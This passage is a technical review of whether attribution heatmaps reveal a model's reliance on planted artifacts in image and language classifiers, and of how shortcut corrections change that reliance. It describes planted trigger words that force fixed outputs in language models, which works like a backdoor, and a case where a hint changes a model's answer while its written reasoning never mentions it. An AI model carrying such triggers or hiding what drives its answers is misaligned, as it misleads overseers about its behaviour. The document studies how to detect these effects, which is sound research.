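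The researchers also calculated shares at different stages of training. A network can only become more accurate on these images by using the artifact more, so the share should rise with accuracy. It clearly did for Gradient SHAP on watermarks, but in most other cases the trend was weak or noisy. Changes in the share may therefore not reliably track changes in reliance.

Partial reliance is harder to test because there is no single correct share. If r is greater than 0.5, the original picture also helps to predict the label. The Shapley value at least gives a lower limit for a nearly perfect network. With neither the artifact nor the rest of the picture, its accuracy is 0.5; with the artifact it is 1; and with only the rest of the picture it is at most r. The artifact therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. The average of the two, divided by the total gain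 of 0.5, is

½ [0.5 + (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

If r is 0.8, for example, the artifact should get at least 70% of the credit. The share of credit that Gradient SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. The share that the gradient gave them also followed the predicted range, but only for images with the watermark. Neither method showed this pattern for the other artifacts, even though Gradient SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

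Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets a real model. The researcher trains a model that has to use a known feature, then checks that the chosen attribution method finds it. Someone worried about rulers in photographs of moles would need to plant rulers of the same size and contrast as the real ones, because a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a thin ruler.

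### Chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays. They added an artifact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and left the negative ones unchanged. The artifact was a hospital tag in the corner, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. When all positive images had the artifact, the networks reached an AUC of almost 1 on test images altered in the same way.

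Their main measure is *confounder sensitivity*, the fraction of the artifact's pixels that rank in the heatmap's top 10%. Unlike the artifact share, it does not account for how much attribution lies elsewhere. It also favours small artifacts, since an obstruction that covers 20% of the image could score at most 50%.

SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. This version of SHAP hides whole regions of the image at a time, and a small tag fits inside one region while a thin line crosses many. Both studies favour a form of SHAP, but Zhou and colleagues tested Gradient SHAP, which is a different procedure. Attri-Net, which generates a heatmap for each disease and bases its diagnosis on that heatmap, had the best overall results. It was also the only method whose heatmaps showed the bright lines in a form people could recognise.

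Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the artifact. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, because a network trained without the artifact should not rely on it. But they included only images whose predicted label changed when they added or removed the artifact. The artifact affected every one of those predictions, so a correct heatmap should have highlighted it, even for a network trained on clean images. This makes the result weaker evidence of false alarms than it first appears.

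### When the artifact is missing from the picture

Heatmaps can highlight the location of a planted artifact even when the test image lacks it. In an experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a 5 × 5 pixel white square in the corner with the label "automobile". Its accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones, compared with 83.5% and 86.5% for a normal network. On images with the square, the highest-scoring pixel was in the square for 96% of gradient heatmaps and 100% of Grad-CAM heatmaps. On clean images, it was in the same corner for 56% of gradient heatmaps and 92% of Grad-CAM heatmaps.

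Highlighting the empty corner may be correct, since the missing square is evidence against "automobile". Someone who measures the corner's share of the heatmap in every image would notice this, but someone who doesn't know about the square would see a heatmap with no obvious meaning.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, got a different result with Grad-CAM. They added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The Grad-CAM heatmap of one such sheep mainly highlighted the animal. They argue that a heatmap of the test image cannot show an artifact that is not there. The textbook's figures suggest that it sometimes can, but evidently not reliably.

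Their alternative is to compute a heatmap over the *training* images. The method first measures how strongly a training image z affects the prediction for a test image t. Write g(z) for the gradient of the network's error on z with respect to its weights, that is, the direction in which the weights would have to change to increase that error. The influence is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

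S(z, t) = g(z) · g(t) / (|g(z)| |g(t)|)

If S is positive, a small training step on z would also reduce the error on t; if S is negative, the step would increase that error. The method then calculates how S changes with each pixel of z, producing a heatmap of which parts of the training image made it helpful or harmful to the test image.

The experimenters tested this on pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained 17 networks, each with a coloured patch in the corner of a different fraction of the dog pictures, from 0 to 100%. To measure reliance on the patch, they added it to test pictures of ships. The networks misclassified more of these ships as the patch became more common among the training dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the patch held up until nearly all the training dogs had it.

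For each network, the researchers took five of the patched ships, found the ten most harmful training images for each ship, and recorded what fraction of the top 10% of pixels were in the patch. This fraction rose as the patch became more common, so attribution and reliance increased together. This is some of the better evidence that a heatmap can track how much a model relies on a planted artifact, because the experiment varies the strength of the shortcut step by step instead of comparing two extremes.

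Five test images per network is a small sample. Part of the rise may be automatic, since the most harmful images are more likely to contain a patch when more training images have one. The method also requires the original training data. Its heatmaps measure something different from ordinary heatmaps, so the result does not show that the share on a patch in a *test* image would rise in the same way.

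### What people and classifiers can get out of a heatmap

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had little or no experience with machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew that the models might rely on irrelevant signals in the pictures.

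Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. Others saw the results of *TCAV*, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept the researcher names, such as a hospital tag. TCAV uses a linear probe, like the one Pahde and colleagues used to make masks, to find the concept's direction in the network's activations. It then measures how the label's score changes as the activations move in that direction.

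The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning about irrelevant signals, no group rejected the reliant models. With the warning, only the people who saw TCAV results did. Heatmaps had some effect: the median rating of a reliant model was 3 with them and 4 without them. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning did not lower the heatmap group's rating any further.

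TCAV gave the suspicious concept its own score, which is easier to read than a heatmap, but this only works if somebody has already thought of testing for that concept. An artifact share has the same advantage and the same limitation. It reduces the heatmap to one number for a known region, so the participants' difficulty in interpreting heatmaps does not count directly against it, but the false alarms on normal models do.

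Hinns and Martens average the attribution on each kind of region over many images. In one of their tests, this revealed that the model relied on a shortcut that barely affected its accuracy, so ordinary performance figures could have missed it. But the approach requires a way to divide each image into regions, and a blur or a faint pattern may not have a region of its own.

Cardozo and colleagues tested how much information a computer can extract from heatmaps. They planted a square, a stripe or noise across the whole image in two collections of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. For each artifact, they trained 100 reliant networks and 100 normal ones, using different starting weights. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network an integrated-gradients heatmap came from, using heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would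 be right 50% of the time.

| Planted artifact | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 72% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier's accuracy was at least 98% even for images that did not contain the artifact and did not belong to its label. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. This result challenges the view that heatmaps are useless when the artifact is missing, but it is less useful in practice than the accuracy suggests, because the classifier needed 140 networks whose reliance on that particular artifact was already known. Meeting that requirement is rarely possible if nobody knows what the artifact is.

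The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance, because the reliant networks had trained on altered images and the normal ones on clean images. Training on noisy images, for example, could change a network's gradients everywhere, whether or not the noise affects its answers. Ruling this out would require a third group of networks trained on balanced data, as in the watermark experiment. The information the classifier used was also not necessarily on the artifact, so the artifact share might miss it.

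### Vision transformers

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2022 experiments on vision transformers. The closest recent studies give reasons to expect different results. Gradient methods and attention-based methods make different assumptions about a network's design, and transformers vary in which ones they satisfy. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers. A method that finds a planted tag in ResNet-50 therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on a transformer.

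Bacha and George compared ResNet networks with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The transformer's heatmaps over training images looked different, with a visible block pattern and often nearly uniform scores within a patch. If ordinary heatmaps have the same pattern, a ruler eight pixels wide could fall in the same blocks as the skin beside it, and the share of the heatmap's total score that lands on the ruler would depend on how the ruler lines up with the grid.

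Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, examined ResNets and vision transformers for shortcuts that were already known. They compared the heatmaps of three models: the one under examination, one trained to recognise the suspected shortcut attribute, and a reference model trained for the original task on roughly balanced data. They divided each heatmap into a grid and ranked the cells by attribution. They then subtracted from the first two rankings what the reference model's ranking predicts, and correlated the remainders. A high correlation means that the examined model emphasises the same places as the attribute model, beyond what the reference model predicts.

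This deals with a weakness of the simple share, because an edge that attracts attribution in all three models should largely cancel out. The researchers also tested the regions they found by changing them. When they masked or suppressed the regions important to the task, the models became considerably less accurate. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced the differences in performance between groups of images. These results are useful evidence that the regions affect the output, but the second combines two changes and does not show how much the shortcut regions contributed alone.

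A heatmap is much less useful when the artifact has no location in the image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated product photographs on top of a large pretrained image model. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. The detector had a nearly perfect average precision of 0.9999, but this fell to 0.7254 when the team converted the generated test images to WebP, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format.

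The first repaired detector still relied on an image's compression history. Saving the same image in eight ways changed the predicted probability for the median image by almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The team tested heatmaps of this detector by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring the change in its output. No heatmap method did better than deleting random regions. On a later detector that depended less on compression, 12 of 17 methods beat random deletion for locally edited photographs, and 8 did for fully generated images.

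The team attributes the first result to the detector responding weakly to the pictures' content, since the detector called 96 out of 100 edited photographs real. Compression leaves traces throughout the image, so the team could not draw an artifact mask or calculate a share. They exposed the shortcut by re-encoding the files, without using a heatmap.

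## Does the measure work for words in text?

Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An experimenter who inserts a word knows which tokens belong to it, so the word has an exact mask, unlike the traces of image compression. The artifact share and the area-normalised share then work as they do for images, with tokens in place of pixels.

But a model represents each token as an *embedding*, a list of often hundreds of numbers, and the gradient has one component for each number. Researchers have to reduce these components to one score per token.

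### From a vector to a score

One option is the L2 norm of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared components). Another is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the components. Suppose a classifier scores the sentence "a dull zorp film" for the label "positive", where "zorp" is the planted word and embeddings have two components.

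| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| dull | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | 1 | −2 |
| zorp | (1.5, 1) | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.5 |
| film | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |

With the norm, the share of "zorp" is 5/7.5, or 67%. With the absolute values of the dot products, it is 0.5/4.8, or 10%. The word makes up a quarter of the tokens, so its area-normalised share is 2.7 with the norm and 0.4 with the dot products. A reader could conclude from the same gradients that the classifier concentrates on "zorp" or that it mostly ignores it.

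The norm measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved in the most sensitive direction. The dot product estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. In the dot product for "zorp", the two components contribute 4.5 and −4, which nearly cancel. Neither number measures the effect of removing the word, because there may be no real word in the sensitive direction or at zero. The norm also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the word is evidence for or against a label.

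Integrated gradients also produces a vector for each token, which must be reduced to a single score. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on shortcuts, uses the vector's L2 norm as the score and treats the highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. Unlike scores obtained by summing each vector's components, these scores don't add up to the change in the model's output.

Deleting a word sometimes leaves a normal phrase, such as "a dull film", but deleting "Freeman" from "starring Morgan Freeman" leaves an odd sentence, and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. Deletion also moves every later token up one place. Researchers therefore often replace the word with a placeholder or a similar word, and the measured effect depends on the replacement.

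### Planted tokens in two kinds of classifier

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested these choices on classifiers that had to use planted tokens. They trained BERT, which is a transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence. The texts were short sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews from IMDB, and toxic and non-toxic Wikipedia comments.

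They added new tokens, such as #0 and #1, to the models' vocabulary, so no natural text contained them. Then they copied some of the training texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by one of three rules, whatever the text said:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same, but only if another special token is also in the text.
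- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone was not enough to determine the label.

On new texts that all contained the shortcut, every model trained with the shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. This is good evidence that the former relied on the shortcut. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so they had also learned the real task.

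The main measure was *precision at k*, the fraction of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one or two). Like the relevance rank accuracy that Arras and colleagues used for images, it depends only on the ranking, so it can be perfect even when the artifact share is tiny.

These are the precisions on the IMDB reviews:

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
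|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(LIME hides random sets of words, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses its weights as scores. Integrated gradients here starts from a placeholder token.)

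For BERT, the plain gradient norm was the best method, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of texts and rules. For the LSTM, the gradient norm found the single planted token in these reviews but only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. A method that always ranks one of the two tokens high and the other low would also get 0.50. Gradient times input found the token in every single-token shortcut for the LSTM but did badly on BERT. So a method that works with one planted word may still fail on a slightly more complicated rule or another network.

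One possible reason the dot product fails on BERT is that the network rescales each token's vector to a standard size right after the embedding layer. The length of the vector then has little effect on the output, so the gradient is nearly at right angles to the vector and the dot product is small, as with "zorp".

Smaller settings also affected the results. With a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input. LIME usually worked better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with BERT's mask token, and erasing words was worse on average than replacing them. Bastings and colleagues think such choices explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the components, found single planted words only 12–13% of the time.

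The methods also disagree on ordinary text. In one film-review sentence, the gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

These experiments measure only misses, because every model in them relied on the planted tokens. They don't measure how often the gradient norm would give a high score to a strange word that BERT doesn't rely on.

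### Actors' names and attention heads

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) compared a more natural artifact with a harmless one. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify two-sentence excerpts from film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3% of the training set.

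That was enough to create a strong shortcut. Swapping the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and swapping the "good" actor's name into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor.

The team then traced the effect through the network. They ran the model on a review with the planted name, replaced one component's activations with those from the same review with a neutral name, and recorded how the gap between the two labels' scores changed. A few *attention heads* in the last layers mattered most. Attention heads copy information from some token positions to another, and these copied information about the name to the final position, where the model gives its answer. Copying only this pathway's activations from runs with the "bad" name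 into runs with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews.

They turned this into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. The score of token i is

score(i) = Σₕ Aₕᵢ × dₕᵢ

where Aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to token i when it writes to the final position, and dₕᵢ is how much the information the head reads from that token favours one label over the other. The sum includes only heads with a large effect on the labels.

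The team tested the method on 1,000 positive reviews, scoring the name in each one twice, once with the "bad" actor and once with a random name. A good method should give the "bad" actor's name the higher score. The comparison checks for false alarms as well as misses, because both names appear in the same place in the same sentence. The new method and LIME separated the two sets of names about equally well by AUC, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between typical scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. However, it had some advantage because the team designed it after studying this shortcut.

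Most names consist of several tokens, and Eshuijs and colleagues tried scoring each name by its highest token score and by the sum of its token scores. The choice made little difference to the separation, but calculating an artifact share requires the sum.

An exact mask can also mislead in a transformer, because later layers move information between positions. The new method scored "10" higher than "4" in the rating "4/10", because the sentiment is clear only once both numbers are known. The team warns that a full stop might score highly because the model has collected the meaning of the sentence there. A mask covering only the name would then contain a low share of the attribution, even if the name decided the answer.

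### The share of a whole text

When a classifier takes an image and a text together, a researcher can also measure how much of a prediction comes from the text as a whole. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, call their version *counterfactual modality attribution*. It searches for edits to the image and text that change the predicted label. It then restores the original image alone, the original text alone, or both, and records the log-odds of the original label. Write Φᵢ for the gain from restoring the image, Φₜ for the gain from restoring the text, and Φᵢₜ for whatever remains of the total gain. The text's share is

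|Φₜ| / (|Φᵢ| + |Φₜ| + |Φᵢₜ|)

The team built a classifier on the language model Gemma 3 and gave it pictures of handwritten digits with short text records. In 2% of the inputs, a planted line that began with "Site:" gave away the label. The text's average share was 41.2% on inputs without a shortcut and 72.9% on inputs where the prediction followed the planted line.

The method flags a prediction as suspicious when the input's three gains are unusual compared with those of reference inputs. At a threshold of 0.10, it flagged 73.8% of the cases with the text shortcut and none of those without a shortcut. At 0.20, it flagged 81.0% of the cases with the text shortcut and 4.4% of those without a shortcut. These rates come from at most 15 inputs per group, each analysed three times.

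The 72.9% is the share for the whole text, not just the planted line. In a second classifier, which used chest X-rays and their reports, the text's share was 71.7% with no planted shortcut, so a high figure can be normal. The flagging works because the shortcut is rare, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common one could go undetected.

The edits identified the artifact line with an overlap (IoU) of 1.00, compared with 0.62 for KernelSHAP and 0.24 for gradient times input. A perfect match is easier for this method because it edits records one line at a time and the artifact is a single line.

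### Language models that write their answers

The simplest test for a model that generates text is a planted word that triggers a fixed response. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. Both did so 100% of the time, but the version trained more aggressively lost much of its general ability. The measure, which divides the trigger's net score by a sum of positive scores, is close to an artifact share.

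| Method | Normal version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (occlusion of tokens) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

An insertion test that checks for the fixed response would give both versions the same result, but the trigger's share differs enormously between them. In the normal version, the trigger reliably determines the response, yet all five methods give it a share below 8%. This is one of the clearest cases of a model relying on an artifact that gets a low share. Perhaps many other words in the prompt slightly affect the probability of the character, and their small scores add up.

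With longer answers, the total used to calculate a word's share of attribution becomes ambiguous, because a language model generates one token at a time and each new token becomes part of its input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to short answers to 120 questions. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%, and formatting tokens 36%. A planted word in the question that received 5% of the total would have 7% of the prompt's attribution and 20% of the question's.

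Leaving out the model's own tokens changes the ranking of the prompt tokens, which dividing by a smaller number would not do. When Nguyen held the model's tokens fixed and recomputed the attribution, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the original. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its raw score changed the ranking by a similar amount (a correlation of 0.57).

A planted word can also affect the answer indirectly, through text the model has already written. Suppose the word accounts for 80% of the attribution of the first generated sentence, and the final answer gets 90% of its attribution from that sentence and 10% from the rest of the prompt. The word's direct share of the answer is 0%, but its share through the first sentence is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

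Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up such indirect paths. They tested this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted and measured how evenly the attribution covered the original sentences. Including the paths improved the result in 17 of 20 comparisons. But the test assumes the model used all the original sentences and none of the inserted ones. The method also discards negative scores, so it would miss a planted word that makes an answer less likely.

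Other recent tests have a similar gap. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compares attribution on relevant evidence with attribution on an unrelated passage, which is close to an artifact share. But two other language models marked the evidence, so the masks show what those models labeled as necessary rather than what the tested model used.

The insertion test also needs adjustment for long answers. A researcher can keep the original answer and measure how much its probability changes when the artifact is added, or have the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares answers by checking whether the new one still implies a chosen sentence from the old one, or how similar in meaning its closest sentence is to the chosen one. Measuring probability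 and comparing answers can give different results, because a model may express the same conclusion in different words.

The measure also depends on which part of the output the heatmap explains. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case where a misleading hint in the prompt changes a model's final answer, while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. A heatmap of the whole output would mostly explain the reasoning, so the hint could get a small share of the attribution even though it changed the answer.

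## What happens to the share when a model is corrected?

Comparing a model before and after correction avoids many of the problems of comparing artifact shares, because the images, masks, attribution method and network design stay the same and only the correction differs. If the share tracks reliance on the artifact, it should fall when a correction works and stay the same when it fails. Several studies report the share alongside the model's performance on a *poisoned test set*, whose images all contain the artifact, whatever their class. A model that still uses the artifact usually does badly on such a set, though these sets have their own limits.

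### What each correction changes

*Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR) requires artifact masks for the training images. It adds a penalty to the training error that grows with the input gradient inside the mask, so training favours weights for which small changes to the artifact's pixels have little effect. The original penalty is the sum of the squared gradients there. Pahde and colleagues replaced it with a more stable version. If gₚ is the gradient of the predicted label's score at pixel p, their penalty is

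(sum of |gₚ| over M) / (√(sum of gₚ² over all pixels) × √|M|)

This penalty is almost an artifact share. The numerator is the total absolute gradient on the artifact, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of squared gradients over the whole image, instead of a plain sum of absolute gradients. In an image of two pixels, with a gradient of 3 on the artifact and 4 elsewhere, the share is 3/7, or 43%, and the penalty is 3/5, or 0.6. RRR therefore comes close to training the network to have a low share. The published shares use LRP instead of gradients, so RRR doesn't guarantee that they fall, but it is no surprise when they do.

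*Contextual decomposition explanation penalization* (CDEP) also requires masks, but it computes importance from the forward pass instead of a gradient. It gives one score, a, to the artifact's pixels and another, b, to the rest of the image, and penalises eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). The penalty is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.88 when the artifact's score is higher by 2.

The methods of *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) represent the artifact by a direction h in one layer's activations, like the one Pahde and colleagues used to make masks, but use no masks themselves. Suppose the activations along h average 5 in images with the artifact and 1 in images without it.

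- **p-ClArC** (projective) sets the value to 1 for every image while the model runs, and requires no training.
- **a-ClArC** (augmentive) sets it to 5 for every image during a round of extra training. The value then carries no information about the label, so the later layers have to learn to do without it.
- **RR-ClArC** (right reason), a later addition, applies the idea of RRR to the activations. It penalises the square of the slope of the model's output along h.

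### A planted text on skin lesions

Pahde and colleagues tested RRR, CDEP and the first two ClArC methods on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. They added the text "Clever Hans" to 10% of the melanoma pictures, at random sizes, positions and angles. After training each network, they retrained only its last layers for ten passes through the data, once with each correction and once without any. The poisoned test set had the text on every picture.

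All figures in the table are percentages. The F1 score combines the fraction of a label's predictions that are correct with the fraction of its true cases that the model finds. The team did not apply CDEP to EfficientNet-B0, a third convolutional network, because the existing software was incompatible with it.

| Network | Correction | Share on text | Poisoned F1 | Poisoned accuracy | Original accuracy |
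|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3 | 7.7 | 19.1 | 86.9 |
| | RRR | 12.0 | 39.2 | 32.4 | 85.4 |
| | CDEP | 78.4 | 7.2 | 18.9 | 86.9 |
| | p-ClArC | 76.1 | 7.6 | 19.1 | 85.4 |
| | a-ClArC | 75.5 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 89.5 |
| | RRR | 16.9 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| | CDEP | 22.2 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 87.9 |
| | p-ClArC | 33.6 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 89.1 |
| | a-ClArC | 38.4 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 88.9 |
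| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9 | 38.8 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| | RRR | 24.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 89.8 |
| | p-ClArC | 62.5 | 38.7 | 29.8 | 90.5 |
| | a-ClArC | 65.6 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 87.3 |

In VGG-16, RRR reduced the share from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on the poisoned pictures rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%, compared with 85.4% on the original ones. The text still made the network misclassify most pictures. Pahde and colleagues think the text's signal was too strong, and that retraining only the last layers did not let the network learn another way to classify the lesions. A gradient penalty also limits only the network's response to small pixel changes, and inserting text is a large change.

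The opposite happened in EfficientNet-B0. With a-ClArC, the share stayed about the same (63.9% before, 65.6% after), while the poisoned F1 score rose from 38.8% to 72.4%. RRR cut the same network's share to 24.6% but reached a lower F1 score, 65.8%. So a-ClArC worked better on the poisoned pictures, even though the share alone would suggest that only RRR had any effect.

Pahde and colleagues suggest that the share barely moved because ClArC methods encourage the network to develop other strategies rather than directly penalising use of the artifact. This can't fully explain the result, because a-ClArC cut the share from 69.1% to 24.7% in another test with the same network design. That test used X-rays of children's hands, with the text planted in half the images of the youngest group, and the poisoned F1 score rose from 49.4% to 61.3%.

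It is also unclear how far the share should have fallen. Clark and colleagues' watermark attracted nearly as much attribution in networks trained on balanced data as in networks that had learned the shortcut. Text with sharp letters might also attract attribution in both kinds of network, so 65.6% could be normal for a network that hardly relies on the text. A reference model trained on balanced data would help settle this, but the study did not include one.

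Pahde and colleagues warn that an inserted artifact can cover medically useful parts of a picture, so even a perfectly corrected model may do worse on the poisoned set. This doesn't explain VGG-16's poor result, because EfficientNet-B0 reached 79.4% on pictures with the same kind of text. Enough of the lesions must have been visible.

The caveat matters more for real band-aids, which the team cropped from some pictures and pasted onto others. RRR cut the share of VGG-16's attribution on the band-aids from 45.5% to 14.3%, and accuracy on the poisoned pictures rose from 71.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy on the original pictures was 78.0%, and some of the gap may come from the band-aids hiding skin.

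The band-aids also show that the size of the share is a poor guide to how much harm an artifact does. Before any correction, band-aids had a share of 45.5% in VGG-16, and pasting them in lowered its accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The planted text had a smaller share in ResNet-18, 37.6%, but lowered that network's accuracy by 53.9 points.

### Three artifacts in three rounds

Real skin photographs often contain several artifacts, so Pahde and colleagues also used RRR to correct VGG-16 for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn an artifact. Each cell gives the share and then the accuracy on pictures with that artifact inserted, both in percent.

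| Corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 71.8 | 45.5 / 71.5 | 24.2 / 68.7 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 / 72.2 | 35.0 / 72.6 | 21.3 / 68.4 |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 12.8 / 72.3 | 16.8 / 74.6 | 16.8 / 68.6 |
| All three | 14.6 / 72.4 | 15.7 / 74.5 | 8.5 / 71.8 |

Each artifact's share fell when the team corrected for it, and accuracy rose, although accuracy on the original pictures stayed at about 80% throughout. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether a round of correction had an effect.

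The share of heatmap attribution on rulers fell from 24.2% to 16.8% in the first two rounds, before anyone had corrected for rulers. Accuracy on pictures with rulers, measured by F1 score, rose by only 0.6 points over those rounds. In the third round, the share fell from 16.8% to 8.5% and accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Similar drops in the share therefore came with quite different changes in accuracy. The team suggests that the network's internal features for the artifacts overlap, which would explain why correcting for one can affect the others. The changes in accuracy are small, though, and the paper gives no error ranges for them.

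### Equal shares, unequal corrections

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced RR-ClArC and compared it with the other corrections on a larger scale. For one test, they added a digital-camera timestamp to half the ImageNet training pictures of a tench, a kind of fish. They also added it to 0.1% of pictures from all 1,000 classes and relabeled those pictures "tench". They computed the share from absolute LRP scores. The accuracies below are for test pictures that all have the timestamp.

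| Correction | VGG-16: share / accuracy | ResNet-18: share / accuracy | EfficientNet-B0: share / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 / 43.5 | 13.4 / 52.9 | 18.6 / 53.2 |
| RRR | 6.8 / 49.6 | 7.1 / 59.1 | 13.2 / 59.1 |
| p-ClArC | 15.9 / 62.6 | 13.5 / 61.7 | 20.5 / 54.6 |
| a-ClArC | 12.2 / 60.9 | 11.3 / 63.3 | 18.9 / 69.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 8.7 / 62.6 | 10.1 / 64.0 | 13.2 / 70.8 |

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, RRR produced the lowest share and the smallest gain in accuracy. In EfficientNet-B0, RRR and RR-ClArC produced the same share, 13.2%, but their accuracies differed by almost 12 points. a-ClArC did not change the share, yet came within a point of the best accuracy. The standard errors of the accuracies are about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. Dreyer and colleagues expected RRR to have low shares because it acts directly on input gradients.

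A second test used photographs of celebrities, in which blonde people seldom wear collars. Networks trained on them learned to treat a collar as evidence against blonde hair. The collars in the test pictures were real, so no inserted artifact could have covered the face or hair. RRR did nearly as well as RR-ClArC in all three networks. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, both methods had much lower shares than the uncorrected network.

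p-ClArC damaged VGG-16 badly in this test. The share on the collar fell from 13.6% to 4.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 82.8% to 60.8% on pictures with collars and from 93.7% to 56.6% on the clean test set. A share can drop because the model has stopped working, so a paper that reports a lower share also has to report accuracy on ordinary images.

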